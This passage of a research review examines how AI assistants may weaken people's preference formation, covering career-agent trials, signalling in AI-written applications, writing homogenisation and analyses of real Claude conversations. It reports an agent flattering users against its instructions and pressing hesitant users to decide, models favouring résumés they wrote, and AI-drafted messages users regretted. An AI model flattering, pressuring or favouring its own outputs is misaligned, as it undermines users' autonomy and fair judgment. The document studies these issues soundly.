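One trial lasted longer and addressed a problem much like Ana's. Serena Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to reflect on their careers either by talking to an AI agent or by answering nearly identical questions on a plain form. The programme took four days of a ten-day study, with a follow-up survey a month later. The team ran it first with 165 students and then with a national sample, of whom 224 finished. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) later analysed every conversation.

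Both versions helped people from day to day. But in the larger study, those who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than those who had filled in the form, and they had explored their options in less depth. These differences were small, between 0.04 and 0.08 in standardised units. A month later, the agent group was exploring a wider range of careers, which was the largest reported difference, at 0.13.

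So the conversations seem to have left people more open and less settled. The agent may have weakened their ability to form a preference, or it may have stopped them from settling too early. If Ana came away from a week of such conversations less sure about the clinic and newly curious about schools, she might be better off. The trial doesn't show which group later chose jobs that suited them.

Soh and colleagues suggested that people feel more ownership of thoughts they write down alone. The conversations suggest a more specific explanation, which is that the agent pressed people to decide. The form asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up with the most doubts. The agent also praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, despite instructions to avoid flattery and to challenge them gently,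 but its flattery had no detectable link to any outcome.

Pressure is a plausible cause, since people may hold a choice less firmly if someone pushed them into it. But the agent pressed people because they hesitated, and people with more doubts probably hesitate more, so those doubts could be the cause instead. Nepal and colleagues call pressure the most likely explanation and acknowledge that their analysis is observational. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly varying how often the agent asks again.

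Longer trials exist, but these did not measure whether people became less sure of what they wanted, which would have taken only a few extra survey questions. Liu and colleagues cite one in which high-school students who had practised maths with AI later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. Another found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. Nepal and colleagues mention a randomised study of chatbot use, with 300,000 messages, that measured loneliness and dependence on the chatbot.

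## Whether words and choices made with AI still show what people want

Suppose Ana knows what she wants. Her assistant, her friends and the clinic manager who reads her application still have to work it out from what she says and does. If AI writes more of her messages and makes more of her choices, they may learn less about her, even if her preferences haven't changed.

### Instructions or past choices

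People can tell an AI agent what they want or let it see what they have chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two ways of conveying a taste for risk. In the experiment, 267 American adults each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed prize or a larger one they might not win. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. They had good reason to write clearly, because the agent's choices could determine their bonus. Finally, they each made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers checked how many of these an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

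| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The agent did better with people's choices than with their own instructions. The difference is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. Instructions improved the agent's performance about two thirds as much as choices did. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. This split probably exaggerates how much people differ in which method works better for them, because with only 13 questions, luck would put one method ahead for many people even if both worked equally well.

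People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom the method made a difference, only 56% picked the better one when they had to choose, which isn't reliably better than chance.

The instructions fell short mainly because people found it hard to put their tastes into words. The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Written instructions can apparently convey nearly as much as choices, but Claude had to see people's choices before it could write instructions that did.

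That is a problem if agents end up making nearly all of a person's choices and only her instructions remain. By these figures, Ana's assistant would lose just three points of accuracy, but the people in the experiment had made 13 choices minutes earlier. The experiment didn't test what happens after a year of letting an assistant choose. Ana would then have fewer choices of her own to describe, and an assistant that searched her order history for clues would mostly find its own decisions.

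A few real choices might be enough to prevent it. Two of the harder lottery choices helped the agent as much as a full set of written instructions, while two easy ones raised its accuracy to only 68%. This fits Laidlaw and Russell's proof that easy decisions reveal little about what people want.

Instructions may also work better outside lotteries. If Ana writes "no job that takes my evenings", she conveys a value that an agent might need dozens of her job choices to infer. But when instructions and choices conflict, an agent has to decide which to follow. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%, so the same person could get different decisions from different companies' models.

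### How a tailored letter stops being a signal

Observers learn more from an action if some people have to give up more than others to do it. Economists call such an action a signal. Writing a letter about one job used to take time that an applicant could have spent sending a generic letter to ten employers, and she was more likely to write it if she wanted the job and could do it well.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted its job. The proposals were short, and before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing.

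Even so, employers valued that effort. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting her price by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. People who had written more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only about $15 to employers, and a higher score no longer predicted how well the job would go. Among people who used the website's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer on a proposal got lower scores.

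A tailored job application letter shows less about the applicant when AI makes tailoring easy. In a made-up example, half the applicants for a job are keen and capable, and the other half apply for everything. When tailoring a letter takes effort, 80% of the first group do it and 20% of the second, so an employer who reads a tailored letter can be 80% sure that its writer is keen and capable. If AI tailors letters instantly and the shares rise to 95% and 90%, the employer can be only 51% sure. A careful applicant's letter is as good as before, but it hardly helps her because nearly everyone else sends one too. For the same reason, the assistant learns little about what Ana wants when she accepts a preselected dinner.

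*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the April 2023 launch of an AI tool for writing cover letters, using over 5 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs. After the launch, the link between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the applicant weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they became more sceptical of everyone. Applicants sent more than three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

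The two studies used the same website, so they don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, which may explain part of the change.

### Who loses

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers could compare little besides price. Employers gained less than 1% overall, because lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers.

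The 19% figure is a prediction for a market where the signal has vanished completely, but real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) nonetheless cites the figure as direct evidence of what widespread AI use has done.

Cui and colleagues found that employers relied about 22% more on applicants' reputation scores, which reflect past work on the site, when deciding whom to contact. The researchers found no change in how many jobs employers filled or what they paid. Employers seem to have coped by switching to another signal, but newcomers have no past work to show. Ana would be in a similar position if she applied to a school, because she has years of experience in hospitals and none in schools.

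These letters mostly signalled ability and interest in the job. Interest is close to a preference, because if Ana spends an hour on a letter to the school, that is evidence that she wants that job more than the ones to which she sent a standard letter. But a tailored letter to the clinic wouldn't reveal her values, such as how much she cares about keeping her evenings free, whoever wrote it. The Freelancer.com studies are therefore good evidence that AI can hide how much people want something, but much weaker evidence that it hides their values.

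When AI assistance removes one signal about a person, another can replace it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a study in which employers judged applicants 4% to 9% less accurately when the applicants had ChatGPT. In another study it describes, applicants could choose whether a person or an AI system would evaluate them. Stronger and weaker applicants chose differently, so the choice gave some information about how strong they were.

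But employers increasingly use AI to read applications too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* reviews earlier research in which language models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people 67% to 82% of the time. If Ana's assistant and the clinic's software used the same model, she could get an interview for reasons unrelated to her ability or interest.

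### Essays about what people care about

University admissions essays come closer to expressing people's values. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, which asks applicants about their motivation and how they plan to serve the public. The programme banned AI writing, but detection software suggested that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay written mostly by AI.

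The admissions essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially those from international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in content, including how much commitment to public service applicants expressed. Yet applicants who used AI were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who didn't, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points per AI-written essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical user.

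Admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written. But in a test with roughly equal numbers of human and AI essays, about a third of the essays the officers suspected were probably written by people. An applicant who writes sincerely about why she wants to work in public health may therefore lose marks because her essay resembles AI writing.

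The penalty is an estimate from observational data, and AI users may have differed from other applicants in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Some officers may also have been punishing applicants for breaking a rule rather than giving less weight to what the applications said.

### When everyone's writing sounds alike

AI can make writing less informative without making it more uniform. After AI arrived on Freelancer.com, proposals varied more in how well they fitted the job, but the variation no longer helped employers. In other settings, AI does make people's writing more alike.

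Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English, about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers then used a language model to turn each piece into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and style. For two pieces with lists $a$ and $b$, they calculated

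$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The similarity score equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower when the texts have less in common. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A program that predicted which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

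When using AI, Indian writers moved towards American styles more than American writers moved towards Indian ones. One Indian writer working without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another who used AI wrote about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any festival. A reader learns less about the second writer, even if that writer enjoys Diwali just as much.

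The suggestions may also have changed what people said they liked. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 food essays that Indian participants wrote with AI and in none of the 24 they wrote without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence on how similar the essays were is stronger, but it is less certain than it looks because the researchers treated thousands of pairs of essays as separate evidence, although the same 118 people wrote all of them.

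Similarity scores can also mislead because they are affected by text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared. When they replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained, so most of it had come from changes in comment length. This is less of a worry for the Indian and American essays, which were of similar length.

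Other results depend on the task and on how people use AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones on 19 of 28 tests. But the AI's first drafts were far more alike than the versions people submitted, so editing restored some variety. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no detectable effect on how similar students' essays were. Average similarity was 0.788 in the comparison group and differed by only 0.003 with AI. The students all wrote about the same reading material, which may have left little room for their essays to become more alike.

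Even light AI editing can change what a text means. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave language models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks of these cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America might not be ready for them. A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite. The team used small models that newer ones have since surpassed, so this mistake may now be rarer.

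Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on AI, who also more often felt that the writing wasn't in their own voice. But participants chose how much to rely on AI, and people with no firm opinion may be more willing to let it write their essay. In the earlier trials of slanted writing assistants, people's own opinions shifted, whereas here a writer could keep her opinion and still submit an essay that doesn't express it.

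### Work that feels like one's own

People sometimes notice that a text doesn't represent them. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) asked people to describe one recent task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that didn't. It analysed 64 responses, mostly from educated people who used AI heavily, so the survey is better for learning how ownership can feel than for estimating how common each feeling is.

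People tended to disown work they had only approved. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt more ownership when they had led the work, rewritten it or thrown out bad drafts. Several said that a bad draft had helped them discover what they wanted, because they could see what was wrong with it. If Ana's assistant drafts a stiff reply to a friend's wedding invitation, she may realise as she deletes it that she is excited about going. Her friend also learns more from the reply she writes instead.

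This matches the dinner calculation, in which nearly all the information came from Ana's refusals. Rejecting a draft can help a person form a preference and show it to her assistant, while approving one may do neither, particularly if she accepts a draft that is almost right to save herself the effort of explaining, as in Castro and colleagues' model.

The feeling that an idea is one's own is still weak evidence of where it came from, as Anthropic's trial with data analysts showed. Other people can't easily correct for AI's influence either, because users don't always admit to using it. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents kept quiet about using AI for emails, and others feared that coworkers would assume they had done no work. Ana's friends may think she wrote "I'd love to come" herself when she only pressed send.

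### Saying what one otherwise couldn't

For some people, AI makes it easier to show what they want. In a study by Wei and colleagues, 42% of respondents said that without AI they definitely could have done the work they felt most ownership of, compared with 63% for the work they disowned. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and one had stopped writing children's books for that reason. AI let them show other people the pictures they had in mind. The disowned work was more often routine emails and formatting, which people could do themselves but didn't care about.

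Second-language writers may benefit for a similar reason. *Exploring how EFL students talk to and through AI to develop texts* (2026), a study of secondary-school students in Hong Kong, cites research in which AI improved the grammar and organisation of learners' writing, as well as evidence that writing with AI can reduce people's sense of agency. If a nurse from Manila applies to Ana's hospital in hesitant English, the manager may mistake her trouble with the language for a lack of interest. AI could prevent that misunderstanding, but it could also replace her account of why she became a nurse with a smoother, more ordinary one, and the manager would have no way of knowing.

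Much more is at stake for people who can't rely on speech and communicate through a device that speaks for them. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes how they must trade off choosing their own words against keeping up with a conversation. Someone who needs a minute to compose a joke may find that everyone has moved on. An AI system that offers her quick replies could let her make the joke in time, but users and the professionals who work with them worry that such systems make everyone sound alike and make it unclear whose words they are. Yet without an AI-written reply she may say nothing, and her friends would learn even less about what she wanted to say. They would learn more if the system offered her several quite different replies, because her choice would still depend on what she wanted to say.

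## What records of real conversations with AI assistants show

AI companies have records of what people ask assistants when no researcher has set them a task, including whether to leave a husband and what to say to a sister. These records show how often people hand such decisions to the assistant, and occasionally how they felt about it later.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

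They looked for "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job, as Ana might be. Claude might wrongly convince her that she is unsuited to school nursing. It might lead her to care more about job titles than about evenings with her children. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out her real reasons for applying, and she might send it unchanged.

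The definition covers what happens in a particular situation, whatever the person is capable of. If Ana sends a misleading letter because she is in a hurry, that counts, even though she could have written a truer one. Deferring to Claude doesn't count by itself, and neither does a harmless loss of skill. So even a confirmed case wouldn't show that a person had become worse at working out what they want. The definition also assumes that people already have values to be true to, so if Ana is still deciding what matters to her, there may be nothing yet for Claude to distort.

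### Why the study measures potential

A conversation rarely reveals the user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over patients. Doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health, so they have the power to override what a patient wants, whether or not they use it.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, a mild rating means someone asks "should I send this now?" but stays in charge. A moderate rating means they regularly hand over significant but isolated decisions, and a severe rating means they hand over many decisions in different parts of life. For value judgments, asking Claude whether one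 is a good person is moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance is severe.

| Potential for distortion | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 conversations | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |

Altogether, about 2% of conversations had some potential to distort a value judgment and about 3% had some potential to distort an action.

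The ratings are rough. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be more than one level off only in the severe cases.

The rates by subject combine value judgments, actions and beliefs, and count only moderate and severe cases. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, about 8% in the paper's text and about 9.5% in Anthropic's chart. Health and wellness, and society and culture, were each at roughly 5% to 6%, while software development was close to zero. Education and career, which would include Ana's job search, was below 1%. But more than a third of all conversations touched on education or career, and careers were the second most common area in which people handed over actions, after personal relationships.

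The study's main weakness as evidence about comprehensive assistance is that it rated each conversation separately. Ana might ask for a week of dinners on Monday, a reply to a friend on Tuesday and a list of jobs on Sunday. Each conversation would probably be rated "none" or "mild", and only someone who put them together would see how much she had handed over. The figure of 1 in 6,000 is therefore weak evidence of how many people live as Ana does.

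### Messages people regretted

About 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages that people then sent to love interests, former partners or relatives. Many people immediately regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages had led to rejection or made a quarrel worse.

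These are the clearest cases in the records of AI interfering with how people express themselves. But people also regret messages they wrote alone, especially after an unkind reply, and blaming the AI can be comforting. "It wasn't me" is better evidence of interference than "I regretted it instantly", because it is about whether the message was theirs and not just how it turned out.

The count probably misses many cases, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in that week's conversations. This is weak evidence that there were none, because someone who had adopted Claude's verdict on her boyfriend as her own would see nothing to report.

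Cases of potential disempowerment were more common among people in distress. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Some people who handed over nearly every decision told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves. A single conversation can't show whether they had lost confidence by relying on Claude or had turned to Claude because a crisis had left them unable to decide.

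### Why people liked the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held across subjects, and whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

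One interpretation is that people's approval in the moment is misleading. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. This evidence is partly circular, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases. Stronger evidence is that people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings, apparently without noticing that anything was wrong.

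Sharma and colleagues also consider it possible that people have a robust desire to defer. Someone who has agonised over a break-up for months may want a verdict and be better off with one. We can't tell from a thumbs-up whether they would still be glad of the verdict a year later, or how they would have rated a reply that helped them decide for themselves.

High ratings could matter beyond the conversation if companies train their models to get them. Developers often use a preference model, a program that scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, which take over people's decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did little to raise or lower the share of disempowering ones.

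### A rise with several explanations

Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June but stayed below 10% throughout. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation.

People also talked to Claude more about relationships and other personal subjects. That can't fully explain the increase either, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude or asking it for advice.

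The increase could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 ratings are about technical failures and 20 of the other 400 are for potentially disempowering conversations, which makes 2% overall. If a better model cuts the failures to 200 and nothing else changes, the share rises to 20 in 600, or 3.3%, although nobody is relying on Claude any more than before. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right. Following the same people over time would help answer that.

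### Asking an oracle

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *LLMs as Oracles*. They studied subjective personal questions and distinguished asking an AI for a judgment, as people once asked oracles, from asking it for help in reaching one. Their typology has four kinds of task, illustrated here with questions Ana might ask.

| Task | Using AI as an oracle | Using AI to help her judge |
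|---|---|---|
| Understanding herself or others | "Is my manager angry with me?" | "What might my manager have meant?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Is it selfish to leave the ward now?" | "What are the arguments for and against leaving now?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Which job should I take?" | "How could I compare these jobs?" |
| Writing | "Tell my sister I can't come." | "Make my note to my sister warmer." |

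A language model sorted about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. One contains conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and the other, collected in 2026, contains conversations that 1,058 people had with various models. When people wanted to understand someone or judge right and wrong, they used the AI as an oracle more than 90% of the time, asking for an answer rather than options. When they were choosing what to do, they asked for a decision only about 45% of the time and for options slightly more often.

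The 90% figure partly reflects how people normally talk. Cheng and colleagues count "Why do I keep procrastinating?" as an oracle question but not "List common reasons for procrastination." Most people would ask a friend the first way without meaning to give up their own judgment. The typology also excludes tasks that an AI agent carries out, so it wouldn't count Ana's grocery orders.

To study longer histories, Cheng and colleagues recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Their records contained about 140,000 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily (r = 0.80), and requests for both decisions and interpretations increased. In the older public collection, the significant increases were in requests for interpretations and moral verdicts.

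A correlation of 0.80 shows that the rise was steady but doesn't measure its size. The 52 people may also be unusual, because most of the 139 who qualified for the study didn't finish it. Both the chatbots and the people changed over those years.

Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's behaviour affects how people use it. Cheng and colleagues analysed an earlier three-week study that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Part of the rise in the donated records could therefore come from changes in the models.

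People also ask AI for judgments more readily than they ask other people. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were facing with an AI, which some of them thought was a human. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages from people who knew they were talking to an AI and 11% from those who thought they were talking to a human. The AI wrote differently when playing a human, which may partly explain the difference. About half of those who thought they were talking to a human still made at least one oracle request, so people don't seek verdicts only from AI.

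### Seeing their own records

The 52 donors first ranked the ways they used AI, then saw an analysis of their records. Asking the AI to decide came fourth in their own rankings but first in the records. Only 12 people correctly named their most common use, when random guessing among the eight uses would have given six or seven correct answers. The program that sorted the messages makes mistakes, but 51 of the 52 accepted its analysis as accurate.

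About two thirds were surprised by what they saw. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" When asked what they would change, 19 planned to use AI less as an oracle, while 7 wanted to use AI more. Another person said they asked AI to make decisions when under stress and went back to working things out themselves when life returned to normal. If that is typical, some of this use is temporary coping rather than a lasting loss of the ability to choose.

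The analysis described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The first description is unflattering, so the wording may have encouraged some of the regret. Cheng and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone changed their habits afterwards.

Still, the donors' answers suggest that people don't simply want to defer. Only 6 of the 52 leaned towards being told what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance. In a separate test, 200 people compared ordinary oracle-like replies with replies from models trained to leave more of the judgment to the user. They preferred the oracle-like replies in the moment, but chose the others when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. People seem to want both, and a thumbs-up mostly records what they prefer in the moment.

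### How many people ask AI for personal advice

Surveys are better than chat records for measuring how commonly people seek personal guidance from AI, because they include people who rarely or never use it. In October 2026, the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of Generation Z adults. Of those who did, 54% found AI more helpful than family and friends, and 30% found them equally helpful.

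An earlier survey, Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, found that 18% of respondents had used AI for advice on personal problems. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the three-point gap isn't good evidence that use grew.

People who ask AI for advice also may not follow it. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 38% of respondents trusted AI's advice on relationships at least somewhat. In AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 35% of adults had used AI for advice or information on a problem such as money or housing. If AI contradicted a free, independent advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% said they would follow the AI. AdviceUK represents such services, so it has an interest in that result. Cheng's donors were also poor judges of their own habits, so respondents may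 not do what they say they would.

### What the records leave out

Chat records don't show what someone would have decided alone. If Ana asks an assistant whether to apply for the clinic job or the school job, and applies to the clinic after the assistant recommends it, she may have been leaning that way already. The trial with data analysts used coin flips to address this problem, but ordinary conversations have no equivalent.

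Even asking an assistant for a verdict can help a person form her own preference. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips which found that people's feelings about the result reflected what they had already wanted. If Ana is disappointed when the assistant picks the clinic, she has learned something about herself, but the record would show only that she asked an AI to decide for her.

Conversation records also mostly don't show what happens afterwards. A survey that Opinium ran for Uswitch (2026), a commercial website, asked 837 British adults who had turned to AI for advice whether wrong advice had ever caused them a real problem. Of these, 23% said yes, and about a fifth of that group said it had damaged a relationship. The 23% is much higher than the 1 in 5,600 conversations with signs of a regretted action, but the survey counted people instead of conversations. If the conversations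 with signs of regret were spread evenly among Claude's users, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have about a 16% chance of at least one. The two figures also measure different things, since a person can follow wrong advice while acting entirely on her own values.

Above all, the records can't show whether anyone's ability to choose has changed. A person may ask an AI to make more of her decisions each year because she is getting worse at making them, because the AI is getting better, or because she has found more interesting things to think about.

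### A comparison over years

A two-year trial could separate these possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign people who don't yet have comprehensive assistance to three groups. One group would get an assistant that planned meals, answered messages and narrowed down options before people asked. Another would get an assistant that did the same work but left the choices to them. The third would carry on as before, and researchers would record whatever AI they used. The first two groups would save similar amounts of effort, so differences between them should mostly come from who made the choices.

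At the start and end of the trial, everyone would rank jobs, holidays and some unfamiliar options without AI, then rank them again a month later. Someone who had come to like whatever she was given would also rank consistently, so the researchers could have people predict how much they would enjoy two evening classes, send them to both, and check the predictions. A close friend would also try to predict each person's rankings.

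If people in the first group became less consistent and worse at predicting what they would enjoy, that would be evidence that they had become worse at forming preferences. If they did as well as the others but their friends could no longer predict their rankings, they would more likely have become worse at expressing their preferences. Repeating the tests after several weeks without the assistant would show whether people recovered with practice.

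The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of d = 0.2 between two groups, researchers would need about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 392$$

people in each. If a third dropped out, they would have to start with about 590 per group, or nearly 1,800 in total. The American trial of $1,000 a month had 3,000.

Keeping the comparison valid would be harder. Some people in the second group would get tired of choosing and ask another chatbot to choose for them, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect. The assistants would also improve during the two years, so the researchers would have to update both versions together. As Schulz's study suggests, participants should be able to have their assistant back after the final tests.

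## Assistant designs that keep people choosing

An assistant could do most of Ana's work and still leave the choices to her. For example, it could ask what she thinks before giving an opinion, or show her options she has never heard of. Some designs give her practice at forming preferences, some stop the assistant's leanings from replacing hers, and some keep her behaviour a useful guide to what she prefers. Researchers have tested several of these measures on people, though often with questions that have right answers.

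### Her view before the assistant's

If Ana says which job she leans towards before the assistant gives its opinion, she has to compare the jobs herself. She can also check later whether the assistant changed her mind.

Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this idea in 2021, alongside two similar ones. They asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in a meal by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from an AI. Some people had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to request it or wait for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

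In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. That independence can lead to mistakes when the AI reads X-rays well. It should be less of a risk when Ana is deciding which job she prefers, since she knows things about herself that the assistant doesn't.

Asking first gives only partial protection. The data analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up a position they had already taken when the agent disagreed. Asking can also backfire, because people tend to like an option more once they have chosen it. A designer could reduce that risk by asking Ana which way she leans and how strongly, instead of asking her to decide.

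### The best case for each side

Those analysts rarely heard why a competent colleague might choose the other option. An assistant could fix this by giving Ana the strongest case for each job, which should make its own leanings less likely to replace hers.

The best evidence that this works comes from a 1984 study in which Charles Lord and two colleagues gave people research for and against the death penalty. People judged the research more fairly when the psychologists asked them to consider how they would have rated each study if its results had gone the other way. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made no difference. Similarly, warnings may have failed to protect people from slanted writing assistants because a warning doesn't supply the missing argument.

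In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories that participants hadn't read. Participants then chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help. These questions had right answers, so the result shows that people can judge between opposing arguments, but it doesn't show that doing so helps them work out what they want.

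The assistant still chooses which options to argue for. If it argues for the clinic and for the school, Ana may forget that she could stay at the hospital. Two equally polished arguments can also make a poor option look as good as a strong one.

### When a person can't answer yet

Hints seemed to do less harm than answers in the fractions trial, but a maths hint points towards an answer the chatbot already has. If Ana hasn't formed a preference between two jobs, the assistant has no answer to hint at, though it can give her what she needs to form a preference.

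*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models this situation with COPREF, which divides a product's features into three types. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge an "experience" feature, and an explanation before they can judge a "credence" feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell. For Ana, salary might be a search feature, the atmosphere of a school an experience feature, and the terms of a pension a credence feature.

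If $S_t$ is the set of features on which the user has a preference at turn $t$, then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{f : \text{the agent covers feature } f \text{ in a way that suits its type}\}$$

If Ana doesn't understand pensions, a question about them adds nothing to the set, but an explanation does. The same feature can be a different type for different people. For example, a nurse who used to work in payroll might only need the question.

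Saracay and colleagues tested the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person saw questions about ten features and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

These figures probably overstate how often the help produced a real preference. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference, but people can give orderly answers based on arbitrary starting points, as the experiment with social security numbers showed. Asking the sweater question again a week later would have been a better test. A group asked the question twice without help would also have shown how many people needed the help.

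### Why no agent passed 56%

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which AI agents help simulated shoppers who behave as the model predicts. Each shopper represents a real person, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns and search a catalogue of tens of thousands of items. It then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed by then.

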